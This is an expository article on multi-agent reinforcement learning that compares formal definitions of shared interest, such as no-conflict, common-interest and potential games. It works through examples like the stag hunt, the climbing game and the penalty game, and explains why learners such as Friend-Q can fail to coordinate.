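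Yongacoglu and colleagues, whose agents minimise costs instead of maximising rewards, call a deterministic joint policy of this kind "team optimal". Each agent in their model has its own discount factor, and they note that a team optimal policy is automatically an equilibrium. For their common-interest games, they require that at least one team optimal policy exists and that every deterministic joint policy that is not team optimal gives every agent a higher total cost, summed over all starting states. This is a form of the strict condition for tasks with many states.

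Christianos and colleagues compare whole joint policies by their expected returns, so their condition can be easier to meet. In the last example, suppose y gives both agents 12 instead of 8.5. Both then want to take y and end the task, so what they would have done in the two-venue game doesn't affect their returns. Their sets of best joint policies are equal, which makes this a no-conflict game. The system is still not cooperative by Fulda and Ventura's definition, because the agents would disagree in a state that neither wants to reach. Requiring agreement even there is reasonable for learners, which may reach such a state while exploring.

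### What each agent's state must contain

So far, all agents have observed the same state s, whereas in Fulda and Ventura's set-up each agent i sees only its own part, sᵢ. They acknowledge that this requires assuming that one agent's state does not affect another agent's state later on. Joint actions may still affect all agents.

Two warehouse robots that each observe only their own position would violate the assumption if the first could block the second by stopping in an aisle. The second robot's future rewards would then depend on the first robot's position, which is not part of the second robot's state. Its value for "both drive forward" would be an average over the first robot's possible positions. That average would change with the first robot's behavior, so the second robot's preferences over joint actions would no longer be fixed by the task.

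Even when the assumption holds, individual states make the strict condition hard to meet. Suppose AA is best for robot 1 in one position and BB is best for it in another. Robot 2's best joint actions depend only on its own position, so they don't change when robot 1 moves and can't match robot 1's in both cases. If every combination of individual states can occur, the agents can meet the strict condition only if the same joint actions are best in all states. So the definition is most useful when all agents observe the same state, or when there is only one state, as in the games on which Fulda and Ventura tested their algorithm.

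## How does this definition relate to other formal kinds of shared interest?

Definitions of shared interest are easiest to compare in a one-step game with finitely many joint actions. For such games, the table lists five conditions, each of which follows from the one above it. Fulda and Ventura's condition is fourth. In each row after the first, the payoffs are from a game that meets that row's condition but not the one above it. Agent 1's payoff is listed first.

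| Condition | AA | AB | BA | BB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identical rewards | 4, 4 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |
| Rewards equal after positive rescaling and a shift | 4, 9 | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 2, 5 |
| Same ranking of all joint actions | 4, 4 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |
| Same set of best joint actions (no-conflict condition) | 4, 4 | 0, 3 | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |
| At least one joint action best for all (weak no-conflict condition) | 5, 5 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 5, 1 |

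Multiplying a reward by a positive number and adding a constant doesn't change the order of the joint actions. Agents with the same order have the same set of best joint actions. If the agents' sets of best joint actions are equal, every joint action in them is best for all the agents, and in a finite game these sets are never empty.

The second game again has rewards r and 2r + 1, which is harmless as long as every episode has the same length. In the third game, both agents rank AA first, BB second, and AB and BA last. But suppose agent 1 always plays A and agent 2 plays A with probability 0.6. Each earns 0.6 × 4 = 2.4 on average. Agent 1 prefers this to the 2 it gets from BB, while agent 2 prefers the 3 it gets from BB. So agents can rank every joint action the same way and still disagree about joint policies that involve chance. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s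 that two agents rank all lotteries over outcomes alike only if their rewards match after positive rescaling and a shift.

The step down to the stag hunt has a more practical drawback. If AA becomes impossible, say because there are no stags left, hunter 1 does best at BA and hunter 2 at AB, so they are in conflict. In the third game, both agents would want BB if AA were ruled out. In general, two agents rank all joint actions alike if and only if they meet the no-conflict condition on every subset of the joint actions, because comparing joint actions two at a time is enough to determine a ranking. Agents that meet the condition only on the full set may agree only on the best joint action.

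The last game is the earlier one in which agent 1 is indifferent between AA and BB but agent 2 is not. Each of these conditions is binary, so comparing two games that both fail it requires a numerical measure of shared interest.

### Common-interest games

Game theorists stated the no-conflict condition in different words long before Fulda and Ventura. *Cooperation and Bounded Recall* (Aumann and Sorin, 1989) defines a two-player game with common interests as one in which a single attainable payoff pair z = (z₁, z₂) strongly Pareto-dominates every other attainable pair w = (w₁, w₂), meaning that z₁ > w₁ and z₂ > w₂.

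In finite one-step games with two players, this is equivalent to Fulda and Ventura's condition.

- Suppose z strongly dominates every other payoff pair. A joint action that yields z then gives each player more than any joint action that doesn't. So the joint actions that yield z are exactly the best ones for player 1, and exactly the best ones for player 2. The two sets are equal.
- Suppose the two sets of best joint actions are equal. Every joint action in the set gives player 1 its maximum, m₁, and player 2 its maximum, m₂, so they all yield the pair (m₁, m₂). Any other payoff pair comes from a joint action outside the set. Such a joint action is best for neither player, so it gives player 1 less than m₁ and player 2 less than m₂. Hence (m₁, m₂) strongly dominates every other pair.

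Both inequalities have to be strict. If z only had to be at least as good as w for each player, the definition would be equivalent to the weak no-conflict condition. In the last game in the table, (5, 5) is better than (5, 1) for agent 2 but no better for agent 1, so the game doesn't have common interests.

The equivalence also depends on the game being finite. Suppose agent 1 names an integer n and receives n, while agent 2 receives −n. Neither agent has a best joint action, because there is no largest or smallest integer. Fulda and Ventura's condition restricts only joint actions that are best for some agent, so it holds trivially here, even though the agents' interests are exactly opposed. Aumann and Sorin's definition correctly excludes this game because it requires a dominating pair to exist.

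The proof holds for any number of players. *Cooperation and Computability in N-Player Games* (Anderlini and Sabourian, 1997) states the definition for any number of players and notes that several joint actions may yield the best payoffs. In its example, each of three players chooses A or B. If all choose A, each gets 3. If player 2 alone switches to B, players 1, 2 and 3 get −1, 2 and 0, so player 2 loses 1 while player 1 loses 4. If all choose B, each gets 0, and no player gains by switching to A alone. The game is much like a stag hunt with three hunters.

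Aumann and Sorin apply the word "cooperative" to outcomes rather than games, and define a cooperative outcome as one that is Pareto-optimal. They suggest that "compromise" might be a better word when interests are not common, since the players have to settle on one of several Pareto-optimal outcomes. In the two-venue game, for example, meeting at venue A would be a compromise for agent 2. When interests are common, the players don't have to compromise because only one payoff pair is Pareto-optimal.

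They wanted to find conditions under which players who each maximise their own payoff must end up cooperating. They proved that this happens in a long repeated game with common interests if each player thinks there is a small chance of facing an automaton instead of a payoff maximiser. The automaton follows a fixed rule that depends only on a limited number of its opponent's latest moves, and for each action, the possible rules must include always playing it. The repeated game then has equilibria in which the players don't randomise, and all of these equilibria give payoffs close to z. Without common interests, the game generally has no such equilibria. Anderlini and Sabourian proved a similar result for any finite number of players whose strategies are computer programs, and showed that it fails for an infinite number.

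### The 21 no-conflict games

In 1966 Anatol Rapoport and Melvin Guyer arrived at the same condition by classifying two-by-two games in which each player ranks the four outcomes from 4 (best) to 1 (worst), with no ties. There are 78 such games if games that differ only in their labels count as one. According to *Integrating Strategic Properties with Social Perspectives* (2025), which revises their classification, they called a game "absolutely stable", or "no conflict", if its expected outcome gives both players their highest payoff. Without ties, this means that both players rank the same outcome 4.

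Christianos and colleagues count 21 games in which one joint action is best for both players. This number can be checked by labelling the actions so that AA is that joint action. Each player can then rank the other three outcomes in 6 ways, which gives 36 games. Swapping the players leaves the 6 symmetric games unchanged and groups the other 30 into 15 equivalent pairs, so there are 15 + 6 = 21 distinct games. In the other 57 games, no joint action is best for both players.

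The same method shows that the no-conflict condition covers many more games than agreement on the whole ranking does. The players rank all four outcomes alike in 6 of the 36 games, but these form pairs that differ only by exchanging the players, so only 3 are distinct. In the other 18 no-conflict games, including the stag hunt, the players disagree about some of the lower-ranked outcomes. In 6 of the 21 no-conflict games, including the stag hunt, BB is a second equilibrium that is worse for both players.

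Most two-by-two games have ties. *Integrating Strategic Properties with Social Perspectives* counts 726 games when players may rank outcomes equally. Under its revised rule, a game is absolutely stable if exactly one cell contains both players' highest payoffs and the game has an expected outcome under the paper's rules. Neither this rule nor Fulda and Ventura's condition implies the other. A game that pays (5, 5) at AA and BB and nothing elsewhere meets their condition but fails the revised rule, because the players have no reason to favour either cell. If BB pays (5, 1) instead, the game passes the revised rule but fails their condition. Without ties, the revised rule and the no-conflict condition are equivalent.

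Knowing that a game is in the no-conflict class is not enough to predict what players will do. The same paper includes a stag hunt with ranks as payoffs, which differs from the earlier one only in that a lone stag hunter gets 1 instead of 0. Suppose a player believes with probability p that the other will choose the same action. The expected payoff is 4p + (1 − p) for hunting the stag and 2p + 3(1 − p) for hunting the hare, so the stag is better if p is above 0.5. Raising the 4 to 100 lowers this threshold to 0.02, and lowering the 1 to −100 raises it to 0.98, although neither change alters the ranking of outcomes.

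Christianos and colleagues state a version of the condition for joint policies. It compares plans made in advance, so it also works when agents have different information. The two rescuers at the doors meet it because they have the same expected return as each other under every joint policy, even though they may disagree about joint actions once their private signals conflict.

### Potential games

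Instead of comparing the agents' best outcomes, one can compare what each agent gains by changing its own action. Dov Monderer and Lloyd Shapley did this in 1996 when they defined potential games. As Garrido-Merchán presents it, a game is an exact potential game if there is a single function Φ of the joint action such that, whenever one agent changes its action and the others do not,

change in that agent's payoff = change in Φ.

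The same Φ must work for every agent. In a weighted potential game, the change in each agent's reward only needs to be proportional to the change in Φ, with a positive factor that may differ between agents. In an ordinal potential game, the two changes only need to have the same sign.

The prisoner's dilemma has an exact potential Φ, which is 0 at AA, 2 at AB and BA, and 3 at BB. If agent 2 plays A, agent 1 gains 5 − 3 = 2 by switching from A to B, and Φ rises by 2. If agent 2 plays B, the same switch gains agent 1 1 − 0 = 1, and Φ rises from 2 to 3. The game is symmetric, so the same is true for agent 2. Φ is highest at BB, mutual defection, which is the only joint action that is not Pareto-optimal.

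In fact, all four of the games from the beginning have exact potentials.

| Game | Φ(AA) | Φ(AB) | Φ(BA) | Φ(BB) | Highest at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common-reward game | 4 | 0 | 0 | 2 | AA |
| Stag hunt | 0 | −1 | −1 | 1 | BB |
| Two-venue game | 0 | −9 | −9 | 0 | AA, BB |
| Prisoner's dilemma | 0 | 2 | 2 | 3 | BB |

Having a potential is no evidence that agents want the same outcome. In a finite game, it does guarantee that agents who take turns improving their own payoffs will eventually stop at a Nash equilibrium, though not necessarily a good one, because each improvement raises Φ and Φ can't rise forever.

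The stag hunt's potential is highest at BB, even though AA is best for both hunters. This matters for log-linear learning, a rule under which one randomly chosen agent at a time revises its action. The agent usually picks its best reply but occasionally makes a mistake, and costlier mistakes are rarer. Zhang, Zardini and colleagues (2024), in *Equilibrium Selection for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, use the known result that, as mistakes become rare, such agents spend almost all their time where the potential is highest. In the stag hunt, they would hunt hares. Other rules that these researchers study favour the joint action with the highest total reward, which here is AA. (They call this "Pareto optimal", a narrower use of the term than the usual one. In the prisoner's dilemma, only AA would qualify.)

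The upper conditions in the first table each guarantee a kind of potential. If rewards are identical, the common reward is an exact potential. If they match after rescaling and a shift, agent 1's reward is a weighted potential, and if the agents only share a ranking, it is an ordinal potential. The no-conflict condition guarantees none of these. For example, suppose each agent chooses A, B or C. If both choose C, each gets 10, and if only one does, each gets −1. If neither does, they play matching pennies, where agent 1 gets 1 if their actions match, agent 2 gets 1 if they differ, and the other agent gets 0. CC is the single best joint action for both agents. But from AA, agent 2 gains by switching to B, then agent 1 gains by switching to B, then agent 2 gains by switching back to A, and then agent 1 gains by switching back to A. A potential would have to rise at each of these four steps,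 which is impossible because they end back at AA. Agents that improve their payoffs one at a time could repeat this loop forever, since switching to C alone always lowers an agent's payoff.

A Markov potential game extends the idea to tasks with many states. Φ depends on the state and the joint policy, and whenever one agent alone changes its policy, its expected return from each state must change by exactly as much as Φ does. In independent policy gradient, each agent makes small adjustments to its policy in the direction that raises its own return. Garrido-Merchán calls Markov potential games the largest class of many-state games with different rewards that he knows of in which this method provably converges to a Nash equilibrium at a polynomial rate. If all agents have identical rewards and the same discount factor, the game is always a Markov potential game, since the shared return can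 serve as Φ.

Garrido-Merchán gives another sufficient condition, that each agent's reward is a shared term plus a term that depends only on the state and that agent's own action. This isn't sufficient in general, because other agents can influence the state. Suppose two agents act once, without immediate reward, and the task moves to a "match" state if their actions agree and a "mismatch" state if they differ. Agent 1 then receives a reward of 1 in the match state, or agent 2 receives a reward of 1 in the mismatch state, and the task ends. Each reward depends only on the state, so it has the required form, with a shared term of zero. But the agents are playing matching pennies with a delay, and that game has no potential. The condition is sufficient if actions don't affect the state. The example also shows that checking the immediate rewards in each state for a potential isn't enough.

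### Private rewards that follow a system reward

A designer with one goal for the whole group can choose which function the agents increase. David Wolpert and Kagan Tumer studied how to give each agent a private reward that serves a system reward G, which the designer uses to judge the joint action. They call private rewards factored if, whenever one agent changes its action alone, its private reward rises exactly when G rises and falls exactly when G falls. G is then an ordinal potential for the agents' game.

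The difference reward has this property because it subtracts from G the value G would have had if the agent had taken its default action, and that value doesn't depend on what the agent actually does. When the agent changes its action, its difference reward and G therefore change by the same amount. Garrido-Merchán proves that the resulting game is an exact potential game with G as its potential. The potential is by construction highest at the designer's goal, whereas in the prisoner's dilemma it is highest at an outcome that neither prisoner wants.

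Suppose two agents can each work (A) or stay idle (B). The system reward is 10 if both work, 5 if only agent 1 works, 9 if only agent 2 works, and 0 if neither does. Their efforts overlap, so together they earn less than 5 + 9 = 14. With idling as the default, the difference rewards are as follows:

| Joint action | System reward | Agent 1's difference reward | Agent 2's difference reward |
|---|---|---|---|
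| AA | 10 | 10 − 9 = 1 | 10 − 5 = 5 |
| AB | 5 | 5 − 0 = 5 | 5 − 5 = 0 |
| BA | 9 | 9 − 9 = 0 | 9 − 0 = 9 |
| BB | 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 | 0 − 0 = 0 |

Agent 1 most prefers AB, because its work adds most when agent 2 is idle. Agent 2 most prefers BA for the same reason. No joint action is best for both, so the game fails even the weak no-conflict condition. But working is each agent's best reply whatever the other does. An idle agent gets 0. By working, agent 1 gets 1 if agent 2 works and 5 if it doesn't, while agent 2 gets 5 if agent 1 works and 9 if it doesn't. So both work, and the system reward reaches its maximum of 10.

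Each agent would like the other to be idle, but neither can make that happen. Their disagreement is only about what the other agent should do, and it doesn't affect either agent's choices. It still counts as a conflict under the no-conflict condition, because that condition compares the outcomes each agent would choose if it controlled everyone.

Difference rewards guide each agent's own action, but they don't divide up the system reward. At AA they add up to 6, while the system reward is 10. Their total peaks at 9, at BA, so a planner that maximised their sum would leave agent 1 idle. When the agents' efforts reinforce each other, the difference rewards add up to more than the system reward. In a three-agent example from Garrido-Merchán, they total 15, while the team produces 14.

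The Shapley value avoids this problem. It rewards each agent with its average contribution to G over every possible order in which the agents could switch from their default actions to their actual ones. These rewards always add up to the gain over the default outcome, but they may no longer be factored. Suppose G is 0 at AA, 5 at AB, 1 at BA and 0 at BB, again with B as the default. If agent 2 plays A, agent 1 lowers G from 1 to 0 by moving from B to A. But the move raises agent 1's Shapley value from 0 to 2, because at AA it adds 5 if it switches first and −1 if it switches second. The difference reward would give it −1 for the same move.

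Factored rewards do not guarantee a good outcome. With difference rewards, the agents in the common-reward game can still get stuck at BB, because the system reward falls if either agent changes its action alone. The game with two workers reaches a good outcome because working is each agent's best reply whatever the other does.

It does show, however, that agents can succeed together without meeting the no-conflict condition. AA is a good outcome by the agents' own rewards as well as for the designer, even though agent 1 receives only 1 there and could have had 5 at AB. AA is the only Nash equilibrium, and it is Pareto-optimal because every other joint action gives at least one agent less. It therefore meets Fulda and Ventura's general standard for a system-optimal solution, although the game is not cooperative under their definition.

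## Why can agents that agree on the best joint action fail to reach it?

Fulda and Ventura trace failures in cooperative systems to three causes. An agent may learn a poor reply to what the others are doing. There may also be a problem they call action shadowing, in which an agent's best reply rules out the joint action it most prefers. Finally, the agents may face the equilibrium selection problem, in which the game has several best joint actions and each agent may play its part of a different one.

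### Poor individual learning

Fulda and Ventura call an agent's policy individually optimal if it is a best response to the other agents' policies. Q-learning guarantees such a policy only for an agent that learns alone, but they observe that groups of Q-learners often learn individually optimal policies too, for two reasons. First, an agent's value estimates can be wrong as long as they rank its own actions correctly. Second, once every agent plays a best response, the group is at a Nash equilibrium, where no agent can gain by changing only its own policy.

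Claus and Boutilier argue that Q-learners with identical rewards almost surely settle at an equilibrium when they repeat a matrix game. The agents must keep trying every action, lower their learning rates at a suitable pace, and explore less and less. If the group is not at an equilibrium, some agent will eventually find a better reply, and because rewards are identical, each such switch raises everyone's reward. When rewards differ, the no-conflict condition is not enough for this argument. In the earlier game where CC is best for both agents but A and B form a game of matching pennies, agents that improve their payoffs one at a time can cycle forever.

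Finding an equilibrium can also take a very long time. *Convergence of Regret Matching in Potential Games and Constrained Optimization* (2025) studies a rule that favours actions which would have earned more in the past. Two players using this rule, with identical rewards and m actions each, can need m^Ω(m) rounds, which is faster than exponential growth in m, before neither could gain more than 1/(m + 1) by switching. This is a worst-case result for a rule other than Q-learning, but it shows that identical rewards don't make best responses easy to find.

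### Action shadowing in the stag hunt

In the stag hunt, agent 1 earns 4 from A if agent 2 chooses A and 0 if agent 2 chooses B. It earns 3 or 2 from B in the same two cases. A learner that sees only its own action and reward can't tell these cases apart, so it averages over them. If agent 2 chooses A with probability p, then A is worth 4p to agent 1 and B is worth 3p + 2(1 − p) = 2 + p, so A is better only if p is above 2/3.

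Untrained agents usually choose roughly at random, so the probability p that the other agent chooses A starts near 0.5. Christianos and colleagues calculate that at p = 0.5 the expected reward is 2 for A and 2.5 for B. Both agents therefore shift towards B, and each shift makes A less attractive to the other agent. B's advantage is 2 − 3p, which grows from 0.5 at p = 0.5 to 0.8 at p = 0.4 and 2 at p = 0. The agents end up at BB with 2 each, although both would get 4 at AA.

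In Fulda and Ventura's terms, B shadows AA. An individual action shadows a joint action if it is the agent's best response, but every joint action that includes it is worth less to the agent than the shadowed one. Here the joint actions that include B are worth 3 or 2, and AA is worth 4. Fulda and Ventura treat maximal shadowing, where the shadowed joint action is also the agent's most preferred one, as a special case, but in a finite game an agent that experiences any shadowing also experiences maximal shadowing. If some joint action is worth more to the agent than every joint action that includes its best response, then its most preferred joint action is too. So an agent in a finite game experiences shadowing exactly when its best response is not part of any of its most preferred joint actions.

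Game theorists call BB the risk-dominant equilibrium of the stag hunt. In a symmetric two-by-two game, this is the equilibrium whose action does better against a partner that picks each action half the time. *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Weakly-Acyclic Games with Noisy Utility Measurements* (2025) notes that some learners other than Q-learners may also settle at BB. These learners make an action more likely in proportion to the reward it earns, and they occasionally choose at random.

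The same calculation explains the results of an experiment by Christianos and colleagues, who trained two standard algorithms on all 21 no-conflict games. Six of these games have a second, worse equilibrium, and neither algorithm consistently solved three of the six. In those three, after correcting a repeated rank in the printed payoffs, A and B each have an expected payoff of exactly 2.5 for both agents against a random partner, so which action the agents learn depends on chance. In the other three, A has the higher expected payoff for at least one agent.

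### The climbing game

Identical rewards do not prevent shadowing. In Claus and Boutilier's climbing game, both agents receive the number in the cell.

| | Agent 2 chooses A | Agent 2 chooses B | Agent 2 chooses C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 chooses A** | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| **Agent 1 chooses B** | −30 | 7 | 0 |
| **Agent 1 chooses C** | 0 | 6 | 5 |

Against a partner that acts at random, actions A, B and C are worth about −6.3, −7.7 and 3.7 to agent 1, and about −6.3, −5.7 and 1.7 to agent 2. Both agents therefore start with C and earn 5. While agent 1 keeps choosing C, agent 2 discovers that B earns 6 and switches to it. Agent 1 then discovers that B earns 7. Claus and Boutilier's learners moved from CC to CB to BB in this way and stayed at BB.

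BB is an equilibrium. If one agent switches to A while the other still chooses B, both agents' rewards fall from 7 to −30. If agent 2 mixes only A and B, it must choose A more than about 77% of the time for A to be agent 1's best response.

Researchers call this kind of failure relative overgeneralisation, a term Christianos and colleagues credit to Paul Wiegand's 2004 work. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Optimism as Risk-Seeking in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as agents adapting too cautiously to partners whose behaviour is noisy. Relative overgeneralisation is what happens to learners as a result of action shadowing, which is a relation between an agent's best response and its preferred joint action at one moment.

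Fulda and Ventura trace shadowing to the Q-learning update, which attributes the rewards of many joint actions to one individual action. This explains only part of the failure, because Claus and Boutilier found that learners that see their partner's actions and keep a separate value for every joint action did little better than learners that ignored their partner. The learners that tracked joint actions know that AA is worth 11, but they choose their own actions by weighting the joint values by how often the partner has played each action. A is therefore a bad reply when the partner rarely chooses it, even if the agent knows the payoffs.

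When two agents have identical rewards and only two actions each, a random partner cannot mislead both of them, so the climbing game needs a third action. Let the reward be a at AA, b at BB, c at AB and d at BA, with a > b. Agent 1 prefers B against a random partner only if b + d > a + c, and agent 2 only if b + c > a + d. Adding these inequalities gives b > a, which contradicts the assumption that a > b. In the stag hunt, both agents can be misled with only two actions because their rewards differ at AB and BA.

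But a bad equilibrium can exist even with two actions and identical rewards, such as BB in the common-reward game. Garrido-Merchán presents this as a conflict between risk and reward, using a game that gives a reward of K if both agents choose one action, 0 if both choose the other, and −P if their actions differ. However, against a partner that chooses at random, the action that can lead to K has an expected reward of (K − P)/2 and the other has −P/2, so the better equilibrium is also the risk-dominant one. Learners that start at random would tend towards it, but those that start near the bad equilibrium could get stuck there.

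No definition of shared interest, even one that requires identical rewards, can therefore guarantee a good outcome. Such definitions describe only the game, but the outcome also depends on where the agents start and how they learn.

### The penalty game

In Claus and Boutilier's penalty game, which also has identical rewards, two joint actions are equally good.

| | Agent 2 chooses A | Agent 2 chooses B | Agent 2 chooses C |
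|---|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 chooses A** | 10 | 0 | −100 |
| **Agent 1 chooses B** | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| **Agent 1 chooses C** | −100 | 0 | 10 |

Against a random partner, A and C are each worth −30 and B is worth about 0.7, so B looks better than the actions needed to reach either optimum. Claus and Boutilier varied the penalty and found that the closer it was to zero, the more often their learners reached an optimum. If the penalty is closer to zero than −8, A and C are better than B against a random partner, so they look better from the start.

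Agents that have overcome shadowing and know that AA and CC are best still have to choose the same one. If each tosses a coin between A and C, they earn 10 half the time and −100 half the time, an average of −45, much worse than the 2 they would get at BB. Christianos and colleagues observed this with a version of Friend-Q, in which each agent plays its part of a best joint action and assumes that the other will match it. In every evaluation, the agents reached either an optimum or the penalty.

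This is the equilibrium selection problem in Fulda and Ventura's sense. Game theorists use the term more broadly, for any choice among equilibria, including the choice between AA and BB in the stag hunt. Fulda and Ventura say the problem arises when agents must coordinate on one of several optimal solutions, but their formula requires only that two different joint actions be best for everyone. It therefore also covers harmless cases, such as when AA and AB are both best for everyone, so agent 1 should choose A and agent 2 can choose either A or B.

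Agents can still coordinate when a game has several optima, as Fulda and Ventura acknowledge. Claus and Boutilier tested a two-action game that pays 10 when the actions match and 0 otherwise. Their learners coordinated within about 50 rounds, reaching each optimum in about half of the trials. Small random differences in early experience were enough to break the tie, and mismatches carried no penalty.

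The problem can return when agents that learned separately meet. Garrido-Merchán considers two pairs of agents, where the agents in each pair earn a reward of 1 for sending matching symbols. One pair learns to send 0 and the other learns to send 1, so both pairs earn the full reward. When an agent from one pair then plays with an agent from the other, they earn nothing, even though all four agents have identical rewards and have learned an optimal policy.

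### Theorem 1 and its proof

Fulda and Ventura's main theorem gives conditions under which none of this happens. In a system that meets their definition of cooperation, the learned joint action is both a Nash equilibrium and Pareto-optimal if:

1. every agent has learned a best response to the others;
2. no agent experiences action shadowing;
3. at most one joint action is best for every agent.

The proof is short.

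- Let â be the joint action that the agents have learned to play, and let âᵢ be agent i's part of it. By condition 1, âᵢ is a best response.
- By condition 2, no joint action is worth more to agent i than every joint action that includes âᵢ. So âᵢ must be part of at least one of agent i's most preferred joint actions.
- **Because the system is cooperative, that joint action is also best for all the other agents.** This step uses the strict no-conflict condition.
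- By condition 3, only one joint action is best for everyone. The previous steps apply to every agent, so every agent is playing its part of this same joint action, and â is that joint action.
- A joint action that is best for everyone is a Nash equilibrium and Pareto-optimal.

The prisoner's dilemma shows why the third step is needed. BB, where both prisoners defect, meets all three conditions but is not Pareto-optimal. Each prisoner is playing a best response. Neither experiences shadowing, because defecting is part of each prisoner's favourite outcome. Condition 3 holds because no joint action is best for both.

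The weak no-conflict condition isn't enough to fix this. If the payoff for mutual cooperation rises from 3 to 5, the payoffs are (5, 5) at AA, (0, 5) at AB, (5, 0) at BA and (1, 1) at BB. AA is now the only joint action that is best for both agents, but agent 1 also gets its maximum at BA, and agent 2 at AB. At BB, each agent plays a best response that is part of one of its most preferred joint actions. The three conditions hold, but the agents earn 1 each instead of 5. The strict condition excludes this game because the agents' sets of most preferred joint actions differ.

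### How demanding are the conditions?

If there is only one best joint action, conditions 1 and 2 together require each agent to play its part in it. Conversely, agents that reach this joint action are playing best responses, and nothing shadows it. So in cooperative systems with a single optimum, the conditions hold exactly when the agents succeed. The theorem is useful in practice because it separates the ways agents can fail, so a designer can address each one.

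Condition 2 depends on the other agents' behaviour as well as the task. One exception is a task in which every agent has a dominant strategy, an action that is at least as good as any other whatever the others do. Fulda and Ventura note that shadowing cannot occur in such a task. Neither the stag hunt nor the climbing game has a dominant strategy.

Condition 3 is the most restrictive. Many tasks have several optima because agents or actions are interchangeable. If five identical robots each take a different one of five jobs, all 5! = 120 assignments are optimal. Fulda and Ventura point out that earlier convergence proofs, including Littman's for Friend-or-Foe Q-learning, also assume a single optimum. They criticise algorithms that need this assumption because it may not hold in real systems.

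Their own theorem has the same limitation. They recommend its conditions because a designer can meet them by changing the learning algorithm, without restricting the task. This can't be true of condition 3, which as written requires a single best joint action, because the number of best joint actions depends on the task. Their test games had five joint actions that gave both agents the maximum reward, so the theorem doesn't apply to those games. An algorithm can get the agents to settle on one optimum, and the proof would still work if condition 3 required only that the agents all play their parts of the same best joint action. But this would assume the coordination that the agents have yet to achieve.

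### Repeated play and the possibility of a fixed rule

The agents in these examples play the same game many times, but repetition alone doesn't ensure that they will teach each other to do better. Aumann and Sorin point out that in a version of the common-reward game, playing BB forever is still an equilibrium, because neither player gains by changing if the other always chooses B.

Their theorem on common-interest games rules out such equilibria when the players don't randomise and each sees a small chance that the other follows a fixed rule that reacts only to its opponent's last few moves (bounded recall).

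The proof works by contradiction. Suppose two hunters are in an equilibrium where both keep hunting hares. Hunter 1 could switch to always hunting the stag. In this equilibrium, a payoff maximiser would never do that, so hunter 2 would conclude that hunter 1 is following a fixed rule and try different actions to find out which one. Hunter 2 would discover that hunter 1 always hunts the stag, and would join in. If this took 20 rounds out of 1,000, hunter 1 would earn nothing for 20 rounds and 4 in each of the other 980, a total of 3,920 instead of the 2,000 from hunting hares. Since hunter 1 gains by switching, hunting hares was not an equilibrium.

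Bounded recall matters because it makes experimenting safe. Suppose hunter 2 feared that hunter 1 was following a rule that starts with the stag but punishes forever anyone who joins in. Hunter 2 might then keep hunting hares, and hunter 1 would have no reason to switch to the stag. A rule with bounded recall cannot punish forever, because it depends only on the opponent's recent moves. The result also fails if the players randomise, since an unexpected move then no longer proves that a player is following a fixed rule. For a game that pays both players 1 at one joint action and nothing elsewhere, Aumann and Sorin report randomised equilibria with average payoffs anywhere between 0 and 1. With three or more players, two of them can use each other's moves as a memory and keep punishing the third.

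Evans and Thomas (2000), in *Cooperation and Punishment*, narrow the result further. They allow any fixed rule and show that the possible presence of friendly rules then doesn't guarantee cooperation. For every friendly rule, there could be a more likely one that behaves identically until the opponent abandons the bad pattern, and then punishes forever, so nothing the opponent observes could convince it that cooperating is safe. If the players don't discount the future, it is enough to include a possible rule that punishes non-cooperation for longer and longer periods and returns to cooperation after each one. An opponent that never learns to cooperate with this rule earns the lowest payoff the rule can force on it, so even a small chance of success makes cooperation worth trying. This result also covers randomised equilibria in games where randomising doesn't make punishment any harsher.

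Such guarantees can fail when players discount future rewards. *Reputation and Perfection in Repeated Common Interest Games* (Thomas and Cripps, 1997) studies players who discount equally, where only one of them might be committed to the best joint action. Even as discounting and the chance of commitment both shrink to zero, in some equilibria that player gets little more than the lowest payoff the other player could force on it.

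These theorems are about players who reason about each other's strategies, which ordinary Q-learners don't do. A Q-learner would still respond to a partner that always hunts the stag, because A would then earn it 4 and B only 3. But the partner has to give up 2 per round until the Q-learner joins in. With a discount factor of 0.9, this sacrifice is worthwhile only if that happens after at most six rounds. If the partner is also an ordinary Q-learner, it cannot make this calculation, because its values are averages of past rewards and include no forecast of how its choices will change the other's behaviour.

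## How well do learning algorithms built on this agreement work?

In the stag hunt, a learner that averages over its partner's behaviour tends to end up hunting the hare. If it knew that its partner also did best when both hunted the stag, it could ignore the average and judge each action by the best result it could lead to. The algorithms Friend-Q (2001), Incremental Policy Learning (2004) and Pareto Actor-Critic (2022) judge actions this way. In all three, each agent assumes that the others will help it reach its own best outcome.

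### Friend-Q

Littman designed Friend-Q for agents that can observe each other's actions. Each agent stores a value for every joint action. For two agents, Christianos and colleagues write agent 1's update as

Q₁(s, a₁, a₂) ← (1 − α) Q₁(s, a₁, a₂) + α [ r + γ max Q₁(s′, a₁′, a₂′) ],

where r is agent 1's own reward and the maximum is over both agents' next actions. This is ordinary Q-learning with the joint action in place of the agent's own action, as if agent 1 controlled both agents. To act, agent 1 finds the joint action with the highest value and plays its part of it.

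Friend-Q learns the optimal joint Q-values from Fulda and Ventura's definition. The partner's behaviour affects how often agent 1 sees each joint action, but not the value that its estimate approaches, as long as the agents keep trying every joint action. The estimates are therefore correct even in games where the agents' interests conflict. The assumption of a helpful partner matters only when the agent uses the estimates to choose an action.

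In the stag hunt, agent 1 learns that A is worth at most 4 and B at most 3, so it chooses A no matter how often agent 2 has hunted hares. Agent 2 does the same, and they reach AA. Christianos and colleagues note that the version of Friend-Q that stores its values in a table is guaranteed to find the optimum in matrix games that have only one.

The algorithm can fail when a game has two optima. In the penalty game, A and C are both worth 10 at best, so each agent must break a tie, and the two may break it differently. Experience doesn't correct this. If agent 1 plays A, agent 2 plays C and both lose 100, each lowers its value for the joint action AC. But agent 1 chose A because of its value for AA, which is still 10. An ordinary Q-learner would at least have lowered its value for the action it had just taken.

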